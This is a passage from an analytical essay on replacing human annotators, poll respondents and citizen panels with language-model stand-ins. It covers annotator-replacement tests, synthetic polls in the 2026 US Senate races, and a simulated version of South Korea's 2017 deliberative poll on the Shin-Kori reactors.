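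C's dissent helped the model pass, because every comment on which the others outvote C counts as a win for the model. The dissent also disappears from the company's records. Three human labels per comment would show a two-to-one split on 30 comments, but with only the model's label, those 30 look the same as the comments nobody minded.

A model that copied C on every comment would also pass. When A is set aside, the model agrees with C and A agrees with B, so the model and A tie. When C is set aside, the model and C both disagree with A and B, so they tie too. With three annotators, the test therefore can't distinguish a copy of the majority from a copy of the dissenter. With a larger panel it can, but it favours the majority. Suppose D and E join and always agree with A and B. When A is set aside on a disputed comment, a copy of C matches one of the four remaining people, whereas A matches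 three. The copy of C loses to each of A, B, D and E on 30 of the 100 comments and fails, while the copy of the majority still passes.

This follows from a theorem in the original paper, where Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets the best possible score by always giving the majority's label or, for numerical ratings, the mean. If two people rate a comment 0 and two rate it 100, a model that answers 50 scores better than all four, even though none of them gave that rating.

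Calderon and colleagues know that minority opinions matter in tasks such as hate speech detection, and they suggest giving more weight to annotators from minorities or to comments that a single annotator flags. Neither change would affect the result for A, B and C. The model would still tie with A and B, whose labels it shares, and once C is set aside, no remaining annotator agrees with C. The weights could matter only if at least one more panel member shared C's view. The researchers also suggest changing the scoring formula, which could help, but somebody has to decide in advance how much a minority objection should count.

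### Later versions of the test

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that a model can fail by agreeing too much. The test uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The researchers calculate alpha for a group of people, replace one person at a time with the model, and check whether alpha rises or falls by more than a set margin. They base the margin on how much alpha differs between two groups of people. The test needs at least four annotators and 80 items.

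GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings, where the prompt told it to answer as an average movie watcher, but failed on judging the truth of political statements. He and colleagues conclude that models are better at matching people's preferences than at replacing people in tasks that require knowledge. Their results only weakly support this conclusion. On the political statements, average alpha was 0.098 for people alone and 0.100 with the model included. Agreement did not drop, and the model failed because the results were too uncertain to establish equivalence. People barely agreed with each other, and even random labels lowered alpha only to 0.090.

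Calderon, Reichart and Dror also helped write a successor to their test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026). It draws three human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's label and compares the agreement before and after. By default, a model passes if the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10 percent. Different people can label different items, as in most crowdsourcing. The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and models passed in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, using the best prompt for each.

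In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, the model's label increased agreement in the panel. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may be a better choice than another annotator from the same pool. That is reasonable when there is one right answer and people make mistakes. On a contested question, however, a model that erased C's dissent would also raise agreement. The researchers accept this, and for studies of differing perspectives they offer a variant in which a model fails if it raises agreement too much.

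They also ran the test separately for 13 groups in the DICES collection of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. Only one, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, passed in every group, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx raters. Testing by group is the most direct remedy for the problem with A, B and C, but each item needs at least three raters from every group, however small.

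The test only compares a model with whoever labelled the items, so the choice of annotators matters even before anyone runs it. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, a 2026 study of questions with false assumptions, describes a typical small application. Its three annotators were all graduate students in language technology. They may be suitable for checking whether an answer corrects a factual error, but passing the test against their labels could not justify replacing the people a slur targets with a model.

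Researchers can also make a pass more likely by trying many models. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic grading, tested an average of about 56 combinations of model and prompt for each of 103 grading criteria. At least one combination passed for 90 of the criteria, but only 42 percent of all 5,787 combinations passed. Some may have passed by chance, so a school should test its chosen combination again on new answers.

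### When disagreement is information

C's reason for disagreeing determines whether losing the dissent matters. If C was tired or misread the instructions, the majority label is better. But if C recognised an insult that A and B had never heard, C's label is the most useful of the three. Pluralists object to treating every disagreement as an error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) raises this objection about hate speech and other contested subjects, where models' labels tend to agree with one another more than people's do and may hide differences that researchers need to see.

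An average doesn't show who objects. Suppose 100 people rate two comments, and 20 of them belong to a minority. All 20 minority members find the first comment abusive, as do 10 of the other 80 people. Nobody in the minority finds the second comment abusive, but 30 of the others do. Both comments score 30 percent, so a platform that removes only what most people find abusive will keep both. Yet the first comment may be driving the minority off the platform, while the second may be a joke that the minority enjoys and others find embarrassing.

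Noise can't explain all disagreement about toxicity. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which, even after allowing for noise, more than a third of annotators on average disagreed with any decision to call a comment toxic. A company can check whether its own annotators' disagreement is noise by showing them the same comments again a few weeks later. If C objects to the same 30 comments and other members of the minority do too, C has a stable view that others share. If C objects to a different 30, C's labels are mostly noise.

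Pluralism allows the minority to lose some disputes, but a platform that knows about the split can choose how to handle it, for instance by asking more members of the minority or letting users filter such comments for themselves. If it has only the majority's label, it won't know about the split.

### Models that flatten groups

A company might try to restore the missing views by telling a model to answer as a member of the minority. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this approach in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and compared their written answers with those of four models told to adopt one of 16 identities, such as a Black woman, a member of Generation Z or a person with impaired vision. The questions covered daily life, political opinions and whether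 particular messages were toxic. For each identity and question, the researchers collected 100 answers from each source.

The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every identity and on nearly all four measures of variety, a problem the researchers call flattening. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five positions. People placed their own answers on that five-point scale, while GPT-3.5 classified the models' answers, which may explain some of this gap. But measures based on the text also showed flattening. For example, models that answered as non-binary people often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, while non-binary participants described using different pronouns and disagreeing with common ideas about who counts as non-binary.

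Wang and colleagues also asked people to imitate groups they did not belong to. On several questions, the models' answers resembled these imitations more than they resembled what group members wrote about themselves. This was most consistent for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. GPT-4, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border. The researchers did not find this problem on the toxicity questions, where the assigned identity made little difference. They consider labelling one of the less harmful uses, and think it may be acceptable for datasets that would cost too much to label by hand.

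They tried two remedies. Giving the model a name common in a group, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants, but this was less true of names common among white people. Turning up the randomness of GPT-4's answers made them more varied, but they turned into nonsense before they became as varied as people's.

The experiments took place in 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist because developers train models to predict the most likely continuation of web text, which favours common views within a group, and because that text rarely records who wrote it. This is a plausible reason to test new models for flattening, but it doesn't show how much they flatten. The researchers make no claim about models trained in other ways, such as on text linked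 to its authors' identities.

### What participants lose

Better models might fix flattening, but Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* that some objections would remain. They reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that explored or offered AI substitutes for human participants in research and product development. Ten favoured substitution, five were mixed and one was critical. The most common argument was speed, which 14 of the 16 mentioned. Eight mentioned lower costs, eight mentioned more diverse answers, and six mentioned protecting people from harm.

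Agnew and colleagues treat some problems, such as invented facts, a narrow range of opinions and outdated training data, as practical and possibly temporary. Their deeper objection concerns power, and draws on the public planning theorist Sherry Arnstein, who held that real participation must give power to people who lack it. A participant can refuse to answer, complain, quit or tell a journalist about an unethical project. A developer who uses a model in that person's place gets answers without these risks. They find it especially strange to simulate marginalised people as a remedy for leaving them out.

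This objection is weaker for crowdworkers, who had little say over the rules. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that much of what is called participation is shallow, but they argue that even people who only supply data keep the right to withhold it. They are right, though one crowdworker quitting rarely changes a company's policy. Replacing annotators is a larger loss when they can discuss the instructions with the company, or when the company cites their involvement as evidence that it listened to the minority.

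Substitution can also benefit the people it replaces, because reading abuse all day is unpleasant. Agnew and colleagues admit that the practical problems with models do not undermine the argument for sparing people from harm. Some members of a minority might be glad to let a model do the labelling, but the researchers say a company should ask them first.

Agnew and colleagues raise another objection, which applies only partly to labelling. Researchers interpret what participants do by imagining themselves in the same position, and they argue that replacing people with AI breaks this connection. A company doesn't need this connection if it only wants to know how many people object, but it would learn more by talking to C if it wants to know why C objected to 30 comments and whether its rules should change.

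### Predicting the whole distribution

Defenders of stand-ins can reply that a model can estimate what share of a group would give each answer, instead of reducing the group to one label. In principle, this also avoids the flattening that Wang and colleagues measured, because a model that writes 100 similar answers as a non-binary person might still give the right percentage when asked for it.

For a yes-or-no question, that percentage is the whole distribution, so the 2025 and 2026 experiments on toxicity and offensiveness labels already test this reply. Models could often estimate roughly how many people objected, but they were less reliable at identifying who objected, and their accuracy varied widely between tasks.

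The replacement tests check only one label per item, so they can't show whether AI estimates match the full distribution of a group's opinions. Omar and colleagues leave a test of whole distributions to future work.

Gordon and colleagues had a different objection, which applies even to accurate predicted distributions. Someone designing a filter needs to know who disagrees and why, but a percentage shows only how many people do. In the example with 100 raters, a perfect model would predict 30 percent for both comments. The difference would appear only if somebody requested separate percentages for the minority and for everyone else. Even then, the platform would have to decide whose objections should count.

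### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes that decision explicit. The person who runs the filter chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women, with the seats divided evenly among four racial groups. The system fills the seats with annotators who fit the description and uses a model trained on past labels to predict how each of them would rate a new comment. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up to reach a verdict. It can also display the predicted votes and find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

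In the example above, suppose the platform reserves half of the seats for the minority. On average, about 56 percent of the jury would object to the first comment (half of 100 percent plus half of 12.5 percent), but only about 19 percent would object to the second. The platform would remove the first and keep the second, although both had the same score among the 100 raters. Reserving the seats changes the weight that the platform gives to each group, while everyone's opinion of the comments stays the same.

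Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for a toxicity filter. Compared with the annotators in a large existing dataset, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. The second figure is high partly because the dataset had very few non-binary annotators. The moderators' choices changed 14 percent of the filter's decisions. The system also predicted individual annotators' ratings better than a conventional filter, with an average error of 0.62 points instead of 1.05.

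A filter trained on majority labels also gives some groups more weight than others, because the make-up of its annotators determines whose labels usually form the majority. Jury learning at least lets people see those weights and argue about them. But its jurors are predictions based on annotators' past labels. They do not discuss the comment, and the annotators may never learn that they were modeled as jurors. The moderator alone controls the jury's make-up. One tool finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision, and a moderator could use it to get the verdict they wanted. Gordon and colleagues limit their claim to well-intentioned users and mention letting communities take part in choosing the jury.

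A group that is missing from the dataset can't get a seat on the jury. If a group has only a few members in the data, the same annotator might have to fill seats repeatedly, and that one person's habits would stand for everyone in the group. Jury learning therefore still requires recruiting people from small groups, though a company can reuse their labels for many different juries.

### Which process users accept

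Real juries might seem more acceptable to users than either predicted juries or ordinary filters. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested this in an experiment with Facebook users in the United States. Participants saw real posts, each with a randomly assigned decision. The researchers varied who had supposedly made the decision: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants then answered questions about the legitimacy of the process, such as whether they trusted it and thought it should have power over such posts.

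The researchers had expected participants to rate expert panels and juries as more legitimate than contractors and algorithms, because panels and juries are more independent of the company. Earlier work suggested that juries would rate highest. But participants rated expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms. Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered more to their ratings than who had made it.

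This suggests that a fairer process may not win over users who dislike the result. It also seems to favour an accurate stand-in, since a model that predicts opinion well will reach decisions that more people agree with. But if the model follows the majority, its decisions will repeatedly go against the same minority. If agreement with decisions drives perceived legitimacy, C has reason to find the process less legitimate than A and B do, and an average over all users would hide that difference too.

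The experiment is less informative about whether people want a say themselves, because the participants rated juries on which they had not served. In their remarks, they often described algorithms as impartial, but their acceptance depended on factors such as whether people oversaw the decisions. A platform could provide that oversight for C by sending comments to human reviewers whenever a predicted jury splits along group lines, as long as some of the reviewers come from the minority.

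## Synthetic polls in the 2026 United States elections

Election results are a better benchmark for a model's estimates than toxicity labels, because officials count every vote and nobody knows the totals in advance. For toxicity labels, researchers have to construct the true answer by paying dozens of people to rate each comment. In November 2026, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested a synthetic poll, in which a language model answers in place of voters, against the results of 14 races. The synthetic poll typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 percentage points, while averages of real polls from the same day missed by 6.4.

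### From personas to a percentage

A synthetic poll starts with a population frame, a table of how many people in a state have each combination of traits such as age, sex, education and party. The pollster draws personas from the table in proportion to these numbers. A persona is a short description of a person, such as a 34-year-old woman in Ohio with a college degree who leans Democratic. A language model then either answers the survey question as that person, acting as a synthetic respondent, or gives a probability for each answer. The pollster averages the responses, usually giving more weight to personas who are likely to vote.

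Suppose 60 percent of a state's adults have no college degree, and the model estimates a 45 percent chance that each of them supports the Democrat, compared with 58 percent for each graduate. The Democrat's predicted share is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 58, or 50.2 percent, which is a lead of 0.4 points. If the pollster assumes that half of the non-graduates and 70 percent of the graduates will vote, the share rises to 51.3 percent and the lead to 2.6 points, although the model's estimates haven't changed. Polls based on interviews also depend on modelling, because pollsters have to guess who will vote.

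A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of sampling error of about 3 points. The same formula applied to 1,000 personas measures only how much the result might change with a different draw of personas. It doesn't account for the model's bias or the way the prompt is written. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that reordering the facts about respondents given to models, without changing their wording, could move the overall result by 10 points or more.

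The online guide *Synthetic respondents* distinguishes this kind of group simulation from a digital twin, a model of one specific person built from that person's traits or earlier survey answers. Companies use both terms loosely. Verasight calls its system a digital twin, but its personas came from a population table and did not correspond to particular people.

### A forecast that memory could not supply

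Most earlier tests asked models about elections that were already over. In a 2023 study that Verasight cites, Argyle and colleagues described thousands of participants in American election surveys from 2012 to 2020 to a model, and its predictions matched 90 percent of their vote choices. Some of that success may have come from memory, since the training text probably included reports of how different groups had voted. A voter's party also predicts most votes without a language model. And even with a 90 percent match, the predicted totals can be far off. If every wrong prediction turned a Democratic vote into a Republican one, the margin would be off by 20 points.

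Verasight ran an out-of-sample test, freezing its forecasts five weeks before Election Day and later comparing them with preliminary returns. The researchers drew 1,000 personas per state from a 21-million-cell table they had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on party identification. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to generate the voting probabilities.

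| | Synthetic poll | Polling averages, same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Scatter that remains without the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the first two, because mean squared error is squared bias plus variance. About two thirds of the synthetic poll's extra squared error came from its stronger Republican lean. A plausible cause is that the researchers fitted their table to the electorate of 2024, when Republicans did much better than in 2026. The errors were largest for the groups about which party and past votes are least informative: young people, independents who leaned toward neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024.

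The model predicted the direction of group differences better than their size. Its estimates of demographic divides correlated at 0.79 with those in the CNN Voter Poll, but were too small.

Fourteen races on one night are a small test because a single national swing affects all of them, and a difference of one winner means very little. Verasight also has a stake in the result because it sells surveys of real people. After the election, it advertised that national polls using its data had come within about 2 points of the House popular vote, while polling averages had missed by more than 4. It also describes itself as a primary contributor of data to the 2026 Voter Poll run by the research firm SSRS, so its own respondents may have helped set the benchmark for the group differences. The researchers froze the forecasts in advance and so could not adjust them to fit the result, but someone else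 might have built a better synthetic poll.

The polling averages were not a very demanding benchmark in 2026. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that pre-election polls got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five organisations' final polls in six Senate toss-ups. The average error on the margin ranged from 2.10 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, and every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats. We can't rank Verasight's synthetic poll among these because they are final polls and their error is measured differently. But accuracy varied greatly between pollsters, and a synthetic poll might do better than a bad real one.

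### Pew's digital twins

Voting is a favourable test for a model because party explains so much of it. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organisation that runs large surveys, tested digital twins on a wider range of questions, including topical and factual ones. For *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), Pew gave different AI models profiles of respondents and compared the synthetic answers with the results of high-quality polls. The twins estimated the public mood poorly overall and were especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults.

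The finding about Republicans is compatible with the Republican lean in Verasight's forecasts, because a model can misjudge what Republicans think about an issue and still overestimate how many people will vote Republican.

In Verasight's test the gaps between groups were too small, whereas *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that twins tended to exaggerate them and made some answers look nearly universal. Differences in the questions and in how models answer may each explain part of this. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another group of the same size support a law. A model that gives every persona its most likely answer will report 100 percent and 0 percent, while one that gives cautious probabilities may report 55 percent and 45 percent. Both models correctly put overall support at 50 percent, so a company that checks only the overall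 figure would miss that the first exaggerates the gap and the second understates it.

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee et al., 2024) had already reported a similar result for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's overall averages closely resembled those of real respondents, but it reproduced the spread of answers and the relationships between people's traits and their opinions less accurately.

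Vendors often recommend synthetic respondents for hard-to-reach groups, for which real polls are imprecise. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population would have about 52 members in a simple random sample of 5,166, for a margin of error of about 14 points. But models also do worse on such groups. Kennedy and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially for less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. When two traits seldom occur together, the model has little text to learn from, and a stereotype of either trait will skew its answers in the wrong direction.

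### Evidence in favour of synthetic polls

The best evidence for synthetic polls may be how close Verasight's came to the results. Its model used no interviews, yet its error was only about 2 points larger than that of polling averages that took many organisations weeks to produce, and both missed in the same direction. Correcting the Republican lean would have removed much of the gap, although nobody could have known the size of the lean before the votes came in.

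Vendors report better results. StatSocial, which sells digital twins, reports in its *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* that its twins have an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 5 to 6 points for opt-in online panels and 1 to 3 for randomly recruited panels. It also says that its twins answer in under two hours, while a random panel takes weeks or months. The company claims "probability-panel accuracy", but 3.3 points is above the range it gives for such panels. Its benchmarks also come from organizations such as Pew and Gallup, whose results are widely published, so a model might have learned some of the answers. StatSocial would make a stronger case by publishing its predictions before the surveys they are meant to match.

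Another vendor, Aaru, forecast the 2024 presidential election with AI agents. On the day before the vote, its model had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, but she lost all four. Many human polls also had those states close to even, so the miss is weak evidence about which method is better.

Vendors also reply that their critics test crude systems. A study by Prolific, which recruits people for online surveys, gives this some support. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, the researchers surveyed 996 people and then tried to reproduce their answers with a model. Using demographic personas tripled the error compared with asking the model directly for the overall result. Similarly, models in the toxicity experiments did better when researchers asked for a percentage than when they assigned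 an identity. A firm that dropped the personas might therefore get better figures, but it would lose the individual answers that make the output look like a poll.

More information about each person may not solve the problem either. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and extra facts about respondents did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. One of these versions was off by 11.3 points on attitudes to immigration. That test used GPT-5, which is now old, and GPT-6 Sol may do better on the same questions.

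### If synthetic polls became as accurate

If the next synthetic poll is as accurate as the polling averages, a campaign deciding where to buy advertising could sensibly use whichever forecast is cheaper. Voters would lose nothing they were entitled to, because the election would still take place.

A newspaper that wants to report what people think of a new law can't check a model's estimate against an election result. The estimate is still right or wrong, since people either support the law or don't, but as with toxicity labels, only people's own answers can show which. A model that has predicted Senate races well won't necessarily predict those answers well. The Verasight study found that models could approximate answers to the most common poll questions but failed on most new ones. Even Verasight's election forecast relied on interviews, because it used Pew's survey data on party identification.

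Some pollsters object to synthetic polls even if the results are accurate. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, its head of survey methods, Courtney Kennedy, says that polls give the public a voice and let leaders know what hardships people face. Kennedy accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but considers asking real people part of the point of polling. This argument is about procedural legitimacy, and it depends on whether real polls do what Kennedy says.

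#### A known chance of being asked

Pew picks home addresses at random and invites people by post. Nearly every adult has some chance of receiving an invitation, and being rich, angry or well connected doesn't raise that chance. This gives polling a modest kind of political equality, which a synthetic poll lacks because it invites no one.

The equality is much weaker among the people who answer. In August 2026, 5,166 of the 5,602 panel members Pew selected completed a survey, a response rate of 92 percent. But according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), the cumulative rate was 3 percent after accounting for people who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out. Pollsters weight the responses to make up for the missing 97 percent. They in effect assume that people who answer resemble people with similar traits who don't, and synthetic pollsters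 make a comparable assumption about everyone.

Opt-in polls, which people join by signing up online, don't give people a known chance of being selected. They also attract bogus respondents, who click through surveys to collect rewards. Kennedy calculates that someone running five AI accounts could hypothetically earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, but only about $22 from Pew's. These respondents are hard to filter out. In Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), one of three screening methods, matching respondents to voter files, increased the error because it removed genuine people.

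Anyone who rejects synthetic polls because they don't give people an equal chance to speak should therefore doubt many opt-in polls too. Kennedy concedes that opt-in polls can be about as accurate as random-sample polls on simple questions about all adults, such as presidential approval, though they have produced false results for young adults and rare behaviours. A vendor could defend the accuracy of a synthetic poll in the same way.

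People who refuse a survey also keep their opinions private. A synthetic poll assigns an answer to everyone in the population table, including people who would have declined Pew's mailed invitation. Few of them would mind if the result were used as a rough forecast, but some might object if a politician cited it to claim their support.

#### Answers that nobody expected

A poll of real people can detect a change of opinion before anyone has written about it. If factory workers in Ohio turn against a tariff this week, some can tell an interviewer. A model trained last year can only infer the change from older patterns or from news its operator supplies.

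Most polls make poor use of this advantage. They offer a fixed list of answers, so a respondent with an unusual view has to pick the nearest option or skip the question. Interviews also understated the Democrats' strength in 2026. Still, even with a fixed list, more people can choose an option than the pollster expected. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Verasight asked other researchers for questions, put them to 2,000 adults and had a model predict the answers from the respondents' traits. The model failed to reproduce the pattern of human answers on both political and non-political questions. Open questions, which people answer in their own words, would further widen the difference between human answers and the model's predictions, because respondents could raise problems that the pollster hadn't thought of.

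#### Evidence that officials cannot easily dismiss

A governor who dislikes a poll showing that 60 percent of residents oppose a new road can question the sample or the wording, but can't deny that hundreds of residents said no. If the figure comes from a model, the governor can truthfully say that no resident was asked. Opponents would then have to defend the model's training and prompt, which they may not be allowed to see.

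On October 20, 2026, shortly before the midterms, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been fabricating survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that several major polling averages had included the firm's figures and that AI platforms had repeated them in answers about 15 races. A synthetic pollster that feeds recent polls to its model without checking them could also use fabricated data.

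*Polling, Part I* (2026) recounts how the polling aggregator FiftyPlusOne exposed Wedgewood. The raw data from a Mississippi poll looked too clean, since the shares of women and Black people exactly matched the state's population. FiftyPlusOne then paid to rerun the questionnaire on the online service Wedgewood had supposedly used, and got very different results.

Neither check would work on a synthetic poll. Its personas are supposed to match the population exactly, and running the same model again would mostly reproduce the same bias. Outsiders could try another model, but if the two disagreed, somebody would still have to ask residents. An honest synthetic pollster can, however, publish its whole procedure, including the prompt, and would in that respect be more open than many real pollsters. Wedgewood also shows that a claim to have interviewed people is weak evidence until somebody verifies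 it.

### Where pollsters draw the line

Pew interviews only real people for its published findings and uses synthetic respondents only in experiments. *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*, from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs surveys, takes a similar position. Verasight and the Prolific researchers would allow synthetic answers for exploring ideas, but not as a substitute for measurement. All four organisations collect data from people, so their advice suits their business or mission, and StatSocial's claims likewise suit its business. The out-of-sample results therefore deserve more weight than either side's recommendations.

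At least one prominent election forecaster excludes estimates made by multilevel regression and poststratification from its polling averages. This method uses interviews from across a country to model opinion in each state or district. The forecaster leaves these estimates out because they can look like fresh interviews in places where few took place. A synthetic poll contains even less new information, so the same rule would exclude it. If the model behind a synthetic poll had learned from polls already in the average, adding the synthetic poll would also count some evidence twice.

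A more basic requirement is to tell readers when responses come from AI. In March 2026, the news site Axios reported that a majority of people trusted their own doctors and nurses, without mentioning that the "people" were AI agents made by Aaru. The claim may well be true, but readers would have taken it as a report of what people had said, and could not have known to ask how well the model had done on similar questions. AI responses are harder to spot when they are mixed with real ones. Around the same time, a small polling firm added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents, so AI agents made up nearly a quarter of its sample.

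### Simulated focus groups for parties

Political parties can also use synthetic voters to simulate focus groups. A focus group is a guided conversation with a few voters, which a campaign uses to learn how people react to a message and why. In Tech Policy Press' *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab discusses research with colleagues on simulated versions, in which a campaign can build hundreds or thousands of voters of different ages, regions and ethnicities. Novelli asks whether the simulation works as a microscope that enhances research or shows campaigns only an illusion of the electorate.

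For parties, the risk of using synthetic voters depends largely on what they do after the simulation. A campaign risks little if it uses synthetic voters to find confusing sentences in a leaflet and then shows the leaflet to real voters, who can still correct the model's suggestions. Greenwood (2026), in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, also accepts that synthetic respondents may offer some useful predictions, but insists that they differ fundamentally from human beings.

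The risk is greater when a party uses the simulation to decide which problems to campaign on. Nobody outside the party sees the result, so voters whose opinions the model predicts wrongly can't find out. Black Republicans, for example, might disappear from a party's plans because the model assigned them the opinions of Black Democrats or white Republicans. No law obliges a candidate to hold focus groups, whereas a public body may have a legal duty to consult. But a candidate who meets a dozen voters can at least hear from them that the question was wrong. To keep that possibility, a party should hold real focus groups with the people its model has the least data on, and use simulated ones to prepare for them.

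## A real citizens' panel on nuclear reactors and its simulation

Polls usually record opinions people already hold, but many public questions concern things most people have never studied. A deliberative poll gives a random sample of citizens information and time to discuss it before asking what they think. South Korea held one in 2017 on whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, simulated it with AI agents based on real survey records. The citizens recommended finishing the reactors, but with all six models tested, most of the agents wanted to stop construction.

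### Why the government asked a panel

Moon Jae-in became president in May 2017 after promising to halt the two reactors and move the country away from nuclear power. But the project was already 28.8 percent complete and had cost about $1.4 billion, and critics warned that stopping it would hurt builders as well as residents who expected jobs. In June the cabinet decided to suspend construction and put the question to a citizens' panel, whose decision Moon promised to follow. The operator expected the pause alone to cost about $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

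*Comparative Analysis of Acceptance Factors for Public Deliberation* (Kim and Bae, 2021) describes how the government's nine-member committee recruited the panel. Interviewers phoned 20,006 people, and 5,047 were willing to take part. The committee drew 500 of these volunteers at random, keeping sexes, ages and initial positions on the reactors in proportion. Of the 500, 478 came to the orientation in September and 471 stayed to the end.

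Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, describes what the members did over the next month. Each member received a 70-page book with one chapter written by each side, and the committee reversed the chapter order in half of the copies. Experts checked the figures in the book but not the other arguments. Members also watched video lectures from both sides and could send in questions. In mid-October they met for three days. In each of four sessions, both sides made their case, groups of nine or ten discussed it for an hour, and every group then asked each side one question.

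On October 20 the committee announced that 59.5 percent of the panel wanted to resume construction and 40.5 percent wanted to end it. However, 53.2 percent wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power, while 35.5 percent wanted to maintain it. Moon accepted both recommendations two days later. Construction resumed, and the government said it would allow no further reactors.

### What changed during the forum

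Many panel members made up their minds, even though the split between the two sides barely changed during the three-day forum. In the first phone survey 35.8 percent of the panel were undecided, and by the end only 3.3 percent were. Among members who took a side, 59.3 percent favoured resuming construction when they arrived at the forum and 59.2 percent when they left.

*The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) reports how members' opinions changed over the three days. Of the 109 members who arrived undecided, 64 ended up in favor of resuming and 36 in favor of halting. Of the 362 who arrived with a position, only 11 switched to the opposite one. There was no control group, so the effect of talking to other members can't be separated from that of the experts' presentations.

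Opinion has changed much more on other panels. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab reports in *National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform* that support for electing more members of parliament by proportional representation rose from 27 to 70 percent in a Korean deliberative poll on electoral reform. Matsui (2020) compares Shin-Kori with a 2012 deliberative poll in Japan, after which support for abolishing nuclear power increased significantly. So nobody could have known beforehand that the Shin-Kori totals would hardly change.

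### The simulated panel

The committee had published anonymized records from its first phone survey. Jang and colleagues sampled 498 of them to match the panel's initial opinions, sexes and ages, and gave each agent a persona with one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. In the main test, they did not tell the agents what the respondents had said about the reactors. The agents chose between resuming and halting, read a short summary of each side's case and chose again. They then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six.

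The table shows the percentage who favoured resuming construction among those who took a side. In the last column, the agents went through the same rounds without seeing one another's words.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
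| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

Starting support in the simulations ranged from 29 to 89 percent, compared with 57 percent in the real panel. The models correctly identified which group was more supportive of the reactors in at least 17 of 21 comparisons between sexes, ages, regions or parties. But their estimates of support within each group were off by 10 to 32 percentage points on average.

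A forecast of no change from the first survey would have been more accurate than any of the models. That survey showed 57 percent in favour of resuming, about 2 points from the final figure, while the models missed by 10 to 29 points. Jang and colleagues also tried telling each agent how its respondent had answered the first survey. Final support then ranged from 43 to 54 percent, still further from the actual result than the first survey's figure.

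When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction, so a lack of information about the real event does not explain their failure. Giving the plant a fictional name moved three models further from the real result and brought none more than 2 points closer.

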